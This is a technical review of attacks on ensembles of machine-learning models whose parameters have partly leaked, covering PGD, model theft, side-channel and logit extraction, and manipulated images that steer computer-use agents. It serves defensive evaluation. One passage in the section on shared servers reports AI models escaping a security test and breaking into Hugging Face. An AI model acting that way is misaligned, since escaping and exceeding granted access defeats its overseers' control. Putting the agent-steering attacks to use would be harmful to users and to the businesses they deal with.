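# Adversarial robustness of model ensembles when some of their parameters are known to the attacker

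## Ensembles, adversarial examples and partly informed attackers

An ensemble is a set of machine-learning models, called members, that do the same task and whose answers a system combines or uses in turn. Engineers mostly build ensembles for accuracy, because members that make different mistakes can correct one another, but they also build them for security. A neural network that classifies photographs almost perfectly will often misclassify one after a change that no person would notice, and an attacker who has the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) can compute such a change quickly. A single change that fools several networks at once is usually harder to find. It can be harder still if the attacker has the parameters of only some members, as happens after a partial leak such as the theft of one model file.

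A system can use its members in four ways, and this combining rule affects how much a leak costs. The simplest rule is averaging, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, write as

F(x) = (1/n) · [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)]

where Fₖ(x) is the list of probabilities that member k gives to the possible classes for input x. The system answers with the class whose average is highest. Under majority voting, the rule in *Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021), each member names one class and the most frequent class wins, so a member that is barely wrong counts as much as one that is wrong with great confidence. A randomised ensemble draws a member, or a few of them, afresh for each query; *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) is an example. And Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's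 in the box?!'*, proposed to deploy members one at a time, so that a customer holds one model and the others stay out of reach. Averaging and voting run every member on every input. With random selection of one member, or with single deployment, one member's mistake is the whole system's mistake.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as a valid input z that lies within distance ε of x and that the classifier puts in a different class. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it must be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ₀ norm counts how many values changed. A common setting for CIFAR-10,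 a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A small calculation shows when a budget is large enough. Take a classifier with three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and the score

s₁ = 2a − b + 3c − 0.6

The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a picture of a cat with a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the score is 0.6. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε lowers the score most by moving each input against the sign of its weight, which means pushing a and c down and b up. This reduces the score by ε(2 + 1 + 3) = 6ε, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.1. With ε = 0.05 the score is still 0.3 and the answer is correct, but with ε = 0.15 the score is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. In general, the attacker needs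 ε to be larger than the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and real images have far more than three. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each had a weight of only 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 could shift the score by almost 1.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under any change within the budget ε. Nobody can try every change to a large network's input, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak attack therefore overestimates robust accuracy. The choice of ε also matters. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the ℓ₂ budget beyond the usual reference value and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

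After a decade of work, single models remain easy to fool. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Language models lack even a comparable measure of robustness. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) points out that researchers almost always let the attacker enter any text, so there is no ε to hold fixed.

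### Projected gradient descent

In the three-input example, the attacker found the best direction from the weights. A neural network has no such fixed weights on its inputs, but its gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each input value at the current point. The gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes it each time. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard test. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it runs as follows.

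1. Pick a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class y. This step needs the parameters θ.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection, written Π.
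5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

As a formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))]

Abdelnabi and Fritz, for instance, use ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), α = 0.0078 and 20 steps, so four steps in one direction reach the limit ε. The attack takes little compute: Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, needed about half a second per image to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier on each of 100 photographs.

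Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein found exceptions, because a fixed step size can stall PGD and the usual loss has a gradient of practically zero when the model is extremely confident. To address these problems, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points. It is still the usual test for public rankings.

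### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A model can defeat PGD even when adversarial examples lie all around the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this gradient masking and defines it as a mismatch between the local gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient masking used to be very common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

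Ensembles are prone to gradient masking because of how they combine answers. A majority vote jumps from one class to another, and its gradient is zero between jumps. A random draw gives the attacker a different gradient on every query. Both obstacles can be circumvented. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), Cornelius, Das and colleagues replaced the vote with an average of the members' raw scores to compute gradients, and Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws. An evaluator who doesn't average over draws can overestimate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a randomised ensemble of diverse models was robust to plain PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members.

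An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences by fitting attacks to each, although the inventors of almost all of them had already run adaptive tests. The thirteen included the diversity-trained ensemble of Pang and colleagues. The same standard now applies to language models; *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests its defences against attackers who optimise with the defence in place. A leaked ensemble needs at least this much scrutiny, because an attacker who has some of its members has probably also learnt how the defence works.

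### What a partial leak gives the attacker

An ensemble has n members, and θᵢ denotes the parameters of member i. The attacker has θᵢ for every i in a set K of m known members, and the other n − m members are hidden. The attack is white-box if m = n and black-box if m = 0 and nothing else about the parameters has leaked. Every other case is grey-box. The attacker computes one change δ of size at most ε, typically by running PGD against all the known members together (a joint attack), and then relies on transfer, which is the success of an adversarial example on a model that was not used to make it. Transfer varies a great deal. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacking each of ten similarly accurate image classifiers in turn heavily damaged the attacked model but did little damage to the other nine.

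The pair (m, n) leaves out much of what matters about the attacker. Cornelius and colleagues record separately whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defence strategy and its settings. An attacker who knows the architecture and has similar training data can train substitutes for the hidden members. The weaker attacker in *Guardian of the Ensembles* has a whole surrogate ensemble built from the same dataset. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume no access to the training data and distinguish three types of attacker. A "static" attacker doesn't know that other models exist, a "skilled" attacker has one model and tries to make the attack transfer, and an "oracle" attacker may have several models. Attackers can also learn from querying the live system. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attacker who lists candidate models, weights each by its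 plausibility, attacks the weighted mixture and updates the weights using the system's answers.

A threat model also needs to specify whether the target is the ensemble's combined answer or one hidden member deployed alone. In the first case, the attacker succeeds if the combined answer for x + δ is wrong, and errors by known members count towards that. If three of five voting members are known and the attacker makes all three predict the same wrong class, the majority vote is wrong whatever the hidden two predict. In the second case, fooling the known three helps only if the attack transfers to the hidden member.

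So far each member has been either fully known or fully hidden, but a leak can also expose part of every member. Split each θᵢ into a part aᵢ that the attacker knows and a secret part sᵢ. This happens when a company adapts a public model and keeps its changes private, or when each member depends on a secret key. By the count above, m is zero, yet the attacker knows a lot about all n members and cannot compute an exact gradient for any of them. With the encrypted vision transformers, for example, the attacker knows the architecture, the training data, the original pre-trained models and how the defence works, and lacks only the keys. A randomised ensemble of four kept high accuracy when at most one of its keys had leaked, whereas a single encrypted model loses much of its accuracy when its key leaks.

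### Between no leak and a full leak

We add a second member to the three-input example, with the score s₂ = a + 2b + 2c − 1.1. This member also gives the cat a score of 0.6. The system averages the two scores, and the budget is 0.15.

| Attacker knows | Change to a, b, c | s₁ | s₂ | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | cat |
| Member 1 | down, up, down | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.075 | cat |
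| Member 2 | down, down, down | 0 | −0.15 | −0.075 | dog |
| Both | down, down, down | 0 | −0.15 | −0.075 | dog |

An attacker who knows only member 2's weights does as much damage as one who knows both members' weights, because member 2's weights have the same signs as the averaged weights. Knowing only member 1's weights doesn't let the attack succeed at this budget. Both cases have m = 1, so the average success rate for m = 1 is one in two, even though the attack succeeds in one case and fails in the other.

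The two ends of the scale do give bounds. An attacker who knows more members can ignore the extra ones, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as m grows. The trouble is how far apart the bounds lie. Cornelius and colleagues tested SHIELD, a majority vote of four ImageNet networks trained on compressed images. Its accuracy was 63.3% without an attack and 1.7% with all four members known. With one member known it was already down to 20.33%. An attacker with no members at all, who trained four stand-ins, got it down to 21.4%, so by this measure the first leak added about one point. By another measure leaks mattered enormously: the attacker could force a chosen wrong class on 64.3% of images with all four members and on none with stand-ins only. (The attack aimed at a chosen class throughout, so one that aimed at any error would probably have lowered accuracy further.)

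Abdelnabi and Fritz also used four networks, trained so that attacks on one would not transfer to the others. When the attacker knew all four (m = n), each network classified almost nothing correctly, as with SHIELD in the white-box setting. When PGD was run on only one known member (m = 1), the hidden members stayed between 88.8% and 95.8% accurate. The datasets, budgets and targets differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two defences, but a defender can infer very little about robustness at m = 1 from a collapse at m = n.

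In the same experiment, a hidden member was 95.1% accurate after an attack on one other network but 98.4% accurate after a joint attack on three. The extra knowledge cannot have hurt the attacker, who could still have attacked the single network alone, so the joint attack was probably not the best use of the leaked parameters.

Most published curves of accuracy against m average over all sets of m known members (six sets for m = 2 and n = 4, and 70 for m = 4 and n = 8). The average of R(K), the robust accuracy when the set K leaks, can be high even when its minimum is low. With eight of Abdelnabi and Fritz's networks and a strong attack from a different family, hidden members were 79.1% accurate on average over all pairs of attacked and hidden network, but the standard deviation was 18.6 points, so a pair one standard deviation below the mean would be near 60%. A company cannot choose which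 of its models leaks, and a thief who can choose will take the one that does the most damage, so the minimum is safer to plan around.

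## How parameters become known

An attacker who copies a model file gets all the parameters of one ensemble member. Other leaks reveal only a few bits of each weight, one layer, or the public model on which a company built its own. Projected gradient descent needs the gradient through the entire network, so an attacker with only some of the parameters has to estimate the rest before using it. The difficulty depends much more on which parameters leaked than on how many.

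### Theft of whole members

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a leading language model. These include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribing employees, compromising suppliers and taking extra copies stored on less secure machines. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems of some kind. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

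The experts mostly agreed about how feasible ordinary break-ins are but disagreed widely about hardware side channels. Their main point of agreement about extracting a model through queries was that its feasibility is very uncertain. Ordinary break-ins are therefore the best-understood route, and they also give the attacker the most, since they expose all of θᵢ.

RAND had in mind models that take up terabytes, and copying that much data is easier to notice. Many ensemble members are far smaller. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights and fits in roughly 11 megabytes at 8 bits per weight. One of RAND's recommendations, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the storage system, would hardly slow the theft of a file that size. Some attackers don't need to break in, because a customer may legitimately have a copy of one member or buy several.

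### A few bits of each weight

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation that reveals data the attacker cannot read directly. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) uses one in computer memory. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim network and disturbs memory cells near the stored weights. Whether a cell flips depends on the bits next to it, so the flips reveal some of the weights' bits. The attacker also knows the architecture and has about 8% of the training images, but never sees the victim's outputs.

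The victims stored each weight in 8 bits, and these bits are not equally useful. Suppose a weight is a whole number between −128 and 127. The top bit gives its sign, which might narrow the range to 0–127, and the second bit might narrow it further to 64–127. A low bit without the top one barely helps, so Rakin and colleagues ignore it. They then train a substitute network and treat each weight according to what leaked:

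- If all 8 bits leaked, the weight keeps its exact value throughout the main training.
- If the top bit leaked, perhaps with some of the bits after it, the weight starts at the midpoint of its possible range. Training pulls it towards the midpoint and clips it if it leaves the range.
- If the top bit didn't leak, the weight starts at random and trains freely.

The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss:

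minimise L(f(x; W), y) + λ · Σₗ ‖Wₗ − Mₗ‖

Wₗ holds the substitute's weights in layer l, Mₗ holds the midpoints, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the last few iterations, Rakin and colleagues drop the penalty and the clipping and fine-tune at a low learning rate. They then run seven steps of PGD on the substitute with ε = 0.031 and give the resulting images to the victim. The table shows the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. A "round" is one pass of the memory attack.

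| Attacker has | Time | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 62.58 | 63.53 | 62.08 |
| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 days | 54.8 | 55.14 | 58.27 |
| Top bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 days | 12.49 | 7.61 | 37.6 |
| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 days | 2.21 | 2.12 | 26.44 |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 days | 1.89 | 1.69 | 17.2 |
| All parameters | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.63 |

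The damage is far from proportional to the share of bits leaked. Within 1,000 rounds, the attacker had half the top bits, which hold the weights' signs, in most layers of ResNet-18. Yet even after 1,500 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy by only about 8 points more than an attack that used the architecture alone. After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had about 90% of the top bits, or only about 11.5% of all the bits, and did almost as much damage as with the whole network. For both ResNets, knowing nearly all the signs was almost enough to do that much damage. The larger VGG-11 was more resistant, and knowing the lower bits as well did strengthen the attack on it.

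Comparison with the architecture-only row somewhat overstates the value of the leak. That attacker trained a substitute on 4,096 images, and it reached only about 73% accuracy on ResNet-18's task. Rakin and colleagues also list a black-box attack from earlier work that used a better substitute and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.47%. Compared with that attack, the leaked bits lower accuracy by less than 20 more points, instead of 60. The victims were also single networks that white-box PGD defeated almost completely, so it is an open question how much leaked signs would help against an ensemble trained to resist transfer.

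On traffic signs, the substitute chose the same class as the victim for 98.77% of ordinary images, but the victim was still 43.5% accurate when attacked using the substitute, compared with 4.32% when the attacker had all the victim's parameters. Two networks can therefore agree on almost all ordinary images and still have rather different weaknesses.

Hardware can also leak a complete model. Rakin and colleagues cite an attack that recovered one from unencrypted traffic between a computer's components. Encrypting the traffic stops that attack. Encrypting memory would stop Rakin and colleagues' own attack but would slow the computer.

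### One layer from the outputs

An attacker with no access to the machine can still work out some parameters from a model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models from OpenAI, with the company's permission. A language model turns a prompt p into a hidden state g(p), a list of h numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary:

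z = W · g(p)

The hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the hidden state has length h = 4,096 and the list of logits has length l = 32,000. Every list of logits is a linear combination of the same h columns of W, so once the attacker has collected h linearly independent lists, each new one is a combination of those. The attacker learns h by counting how many lists it takes to reach this point. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then gives W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

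The commercial interfaces returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but they let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to reconstruct the full set of logits. They extracted the matrix from OpenAI's ada model for $4 and from babbage for $12. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that extracting the full matrices from these models would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

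This is a long way from white-box access. In LLaMA 7B, W holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. More importantly, it is the wrong 2% for an attacker who needs a gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · Wᵀ · ∇_z L

where J describes how the hidden state responds to small changes in the input. The attacker can compute ∇_z L from the outputs and now has W, apart from the unknown matrix, but J depends on all the layers below. This is like knowing where the hidden state should move without knowing which change to the input would move it there.

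This attack does not work on most of the ensembles in robustness research. It needs a model with more outputs than hidden values, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs and usually hundreds of hidden values. Averaging the members' probabilities also hinders the attack, because the average is not a simple function of one hidden state.

OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many leading models' interfaces still expose values for the top 20 tokens. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that an attacker who sees only which tokens the model chooses can recover the original logits by exploiting rounding in computer arithmetic. Earlier methods recovered only the differences between logits. The new method extracted the complete 512 × 64 output layer of a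 small pretrained model, but no earlier layers.

Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the layer below the last one is hard to recover because many different weights produce the same outputs. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. This prevents an attacker from making an exact copy, but it probably protects the model very little. Two networks with the same outputs for every possible input also have the same input gradients, so an attacker could use either. The main obstacle is finding any equivalent network for a large transformer, the standard design for language models.

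Attackers have come much closer with small networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extracts parameters from class labels alone, in small fully connected networks and LeNet-5, an early image classifier. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the extraction, and that finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They proposed recovering the neuron's parameters from later layers. Work on transformers mostly simplifies the problem. For example, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) targets one block and assumes the attacker can feed inputs directly into it, which no ordinary user of a language model can do.

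Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, copies the model's abilities but does not recover its parameters. It happens on a large scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based companies of using it on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An attacker who distils a member of the ensemble gets only a substitute for it, so m stays at zero. The traffic-sign result is a reason not to assume that the substitute shares the member's weaknesses.

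### Members built on a public model

Companies often start from a model that anyone can download and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The parameters of member i are then

θᵢ = θ₀ + Δᵢ

where θ₀ is the public base and Δᵢ is the private change. If all n members start from the same base, the attacker has θ₀ for every one of them before anything has been stolen. As RAND notes, there is no value in securing copies of a model that is already public.

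Fine-tuning sometimes leaves most of the base model's weights unchanged. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack on a version of BERT, an older public language model, whose owner had trained only the last layer. The attacker feeds in random inputs, computes the hidden states with the public weights, and fits the last layer's weight matrix to the observed outputs. This gives the attacker the whole model, whereas recovering the last layer of an OpenAI model left almost all of its parameters secret.

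If fine-tuning changes every weight, the attacker has only an approximation of the member's weights. That approximation can still be very good for an attack, because PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient value. Fine-tuning therefore protects the member only if it flips the signs of values large enough to affect the attack. For example, suppose the base is the earlier three-input classifier, with weights 2, −1 and 3, and fine-tuning changes them to 1.8, −1.2 and 3.1. All the signs stay the same, so the best attack on the base is also the best attack on the fine-tuned member.

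*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) measured this kind of transfer on computer-use agents, models that operate a web browser from screenshots. The agent had to choose one of five products in an online shop, and the attacker could alter one product's picture by at most 8/255 per colour value. The attack optimises the picture to draw the model's attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the screen) away from the other products, rather than to produce a particular output. Across four open models, the agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% for the original picture.

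Seip and Hein then tested whether pictures made to attack a public base model, Qwen3-VL, also worked on fine-tuned versions of it. With prompts that asked for reasoning before an action, the pictures succeeded 94.4% of the time on the base model, 93.3% on one fine-tuned version, PEARL, and 94.0% on another, SEA-LION. On a third, Cosmos-Reason2, they succeeded 57.8% of the time with those prompts and 35.0% with prompts that asked only for an action. Seip and Hein attributed the difference to how much fine-tuning had altered the base model. A company that fine-tunes to improve its product has no particular reason to alter the model enough to weaken these attacks.

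The attacker doesn't need to know which base a company used. One picture optimised jointly against three bases, including Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, succeeded about 89% of the time on SEA-LION, about 50% on Cosmos-Reason2 and 62% to 67% on a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.6V. It did little better than an unaltered picture against two proprietary models, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. The shared base therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the proprietary models may differ in other ways too.

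Seip and Hein name four computer-use agents whose developers fine-tuned them from existing vision-language models: UI-TARS, EvoCUA, Browser Use and Yutori's Navigator. These examples show that developers do this, but not what proportion of deployed systems share a base model.

### Leaks that happen together

A public base model exposes some of the parameters of every member at once, and theft can expose all of them. If all n members are stored on one server, a single break-in raises m, the number of members known to the attacker, from 0 to n. Developers can create this risk unintentionally, because it is convenient to keep members that vote or average their answers on the same machine.

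How an ensemble's members are stored greatly affects the chance that an attacker steals a majority of them, even when the average number stolen stays the same. Suppose an ensemble has five voting members, and each server has a 10% chance of a break-in over some period. An attacker with three members controls the majority.

| | One shared server | Five independent servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stolen members | 0.5 | 0.5 |
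| Chance of losing at least one | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of losing at least three | 10% | 0.86% |
| Chance of losing all five | 10% | 0.001% |

Separate servers make a small leak four times as likely and a majority leak about one-twelfth as likely. Whether this helps overall depends on how much damage one known member does. The setups can be compared by their expected robust accuracy, Σ P(K) · R(K), where P(K) is the probability that exactly the set K leaks, R(K) is the robust accuracy when it does, and the sum covers all possible sets, including the empty one. Separation looks good if R(K) stays high until the third member leaks, but much worse if the first leak does most of the damage, as it did for SHIELD when measured by plain accuracy.

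A company can store ensemble members separately and still follow RAND's recommendation, for each member, to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. The recommendation concerns copies of one model, where each extra copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the same weights, whereas ensemble members have different weights. If the company stores all the members together, the central store in this example would need a break-in risk below 0.86% to protect the majority as well as five ordinary servers do.

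Separate servers are independent only if nothing else connects them. An attacker could get into all five through a shared administrator account, supplier or unpatched program. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts millions of AI models. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Stolen credentials could open every private model in an account. In the five-server example, adding a 1% chance that someone steals a shared administrator password raises the chance of losing at least three members from 0.86% to 1.85%, and the chance of losing all five from one in 100,000 to about one in 100.

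## Gradient attacks on the known members

An attacker who has the parameters of m members can compute an exact gradient for each, but PGD needs a single direction at every step, so a joint attack merges the m gradients into one. The merging method affects how many known members the attack fools and how often it also fools a hidden member. Most published attacks start from a plain average, but some ensembles resist attacks that use this average much better than they resist a careful attack.

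### The steps of a joint attack

1. Choose which known members to use.
2. Combine their outputs, losses or gradients into one objective, with a weight wₖ for each member k. The weights add up to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input. This takes a pass through every chosen member, so the cost grows in proportion to their number.
4. Update the input and project it back into the budget as in ordinary PGD, then return to step 3.

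For images, the final step is to round the colour values, because an image file stores them as whole numbers. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) points out that several studies test unrounded images, which an attacker could not save to such a file, and recommends saving the images to a file before testing them.

An attacker without enough computing power to use all m members has to choose among them, and near-duplicates waste computation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) compares models by the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Its method starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any model already chosen is lowest.

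However, Seip and Hein found that a product picture optimised against three vision-language models at once worked less well on each of them than a picture made for that model alone. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives a similar trade-off in theory between the diversity of the models and how thoroughly the attack fools them.

### What to combine

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for averaging probabilities, logits and losses. The table adds two options. pₖ is member k's probability for the correct class y, zₖ is its list of logits, and Lₖ = −log pₖ is its loss.

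| What the attacker combines | What the attack follows |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | the gradient of −log(Σ wₖpₖ) |
| Logits | the gradient of −log softmax(Σ wₖzₖ), taken at class y |
| Losses | the gradient of Σ wₖLₖ |
| Scaled gradients | Σ wₖ · ∇Lₖ / ‖∇Lₖ‖ |
| The least-fooled member | the gradient of the smallest Lₖ |

Averaging the known members' gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of their average loss, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The results differ only if the attacker first rescales the gradients, for instance to the same length.

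With two classes, it is easy to see why the directions differ. Let member k's lead dₖ be its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the wrong one. The member is right as long as dₖ is positive, and pₖ = 1/(1 + e^(−dₖ)). By the chain rule, every row of the table becomes a weighted sum of the same gradients, −∇dₖ. If the attacker sets all the wₖ equal, the remaining weights are as follows:

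- Averaging logits gives every member the same weight.
- Averaging losses gives member k a weight of 1 − pₖ.
- Averaging probabilities gives it pₖ(1 − pₖ).
- Scaling the gradients gives it 1/‖∇dₖ‖.
- The last option gives all the weight to the member with the largest lead.

Suppose that, partway through an attack on three members, A is still confidently right, B is barely right and C is already wrong. The table shows each member's percentage of the total weight, assuming the three gradients ∇dₖ have the same length.

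| Member | Lead | Logits or scaled gradients | Losses | Probabilities | Least-fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 33.3 | 75.4 | 32.9 | 0 |

Averaging the members' losses puts three quarters of the weight on a member that is already wrong, while averaging their probabilities puts most of the weight on the undecided member and very little on the confident one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, these weights matter only for input values where the members' gradients have different signs, because there the weights determine which member's sign the attack follows.

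The two three-input members from earlier, s₁ = 2a − b + 3c − 0.6 and s₂ = a + 2b + 2c − 1.1, have weights of opposite signs only on b. With a budget of 0.15, the best attack on their average lowered all three inputs by 0.15 and left scores of 0 and −0.15, so member 1 was on the boundary. An attack on the least-fooled member lowers a and c by 0.15 but b by only 0.1, which brings both scores to −0.05. This attack fools both members, although it lowers the average score less (to −0.05 instead of −0.075). An attacker would prefer the first attack if the system averages scores and the second if it might use either member alone.

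Xiong and colleagues took averaged logits as their baseline because earlier work had found them to transfer better than averaged probabilities or losses.

### Obscured and conflicting gradients

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that evaluations using standard attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness of ensembles trained to discourage attacks from transferring between members.

One is the combining rule, which can mask gradients. If a system averages probabilities, a very confident member contributes almost no gradient. At a lead of 20, the weight pₖ(1 − pₖ) is about two billionths. A majority vote has no useful gradient. An attacker with the parameters can avoid both kinds of masking by using the members' logits.

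The other obstacle is that the members' gradients can conflict. Several defences train members so that their gradients are as close to perpendicular as possible. If eight gradients of equal length are perpendicular to one another, a small step along their average changes each member's loss by only 1/√8, or about 35%, as much as an equally long step along that member's own gradient. If some gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel. The attack may then fool most of the members while the ensemble's prediction stays correct. Conversely, Yu and colleagues fooled ensembles in which most members were still correct.

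MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, changes the weights as the attack proceeds. With more than two classes, a member's lead is its logit for the correct class minus its highest other logit. The ensemble's combined answer has a lead D of its own. MORA weights each member by how much a change in its lead would change D:

λₖ = ∂D/∂dₖ

A member that the attack has already fooled gets a weight of zero. For the others, if the system averages logits, the weights are all equal. If it averages probabilities or takes votes, the weight is

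λₖ = (1/(τn)) · s_r · (1 + s_y − s_r)

where s_y and s_r are the probabilities that member k gives to the correct class and its strongest rival after dividing its logits by a "temperature" τ. A higher temperature makes the member look less certain. In the example of members A, B and C, the weights at τ = 1 are 8%, 92% and 0%. At τ = 5, the value that Yu and colleagues used for averaged probabilities, they are 46%, 54% and 0%, so the confident member A no longer drops out.

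The attack then maximises

L(β · N(Σ λₖzₖ) + (1 − β) · N(Z), y)

where Z is the ensemble's own output and N divides a list of scores by the lead of the correct class, so that the loss doesn't flatten out when the model is very confident. The number β sets how far the attack relies on the reweighted members. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps for each of five values of β from 0 to 1, with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous direction) and a step size that shrinks over time. Their strongest version added 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes.

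Yu and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10. ADP is the diversity training of Pang and colleagues, GAL trains members to have dissimilar gradients, TRS does this and also makes their losses smoother, and DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for ensembles of five members that average their probabilities, under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The "earlier estimate" comes from each defence's inventors, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues had to retrain.

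| Defence | Earlier estimate | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 25.14 | 7.10 | 2.18 | 0.67 |
| GAL | 41.38 | 37.59 | 23.90 | 16.05 |
| DVERGE | 55.72 | 54.61 | 43.29 | 39.50 |
| TRS | 23.17 | 15.91 | 13.20 | 12.47 |

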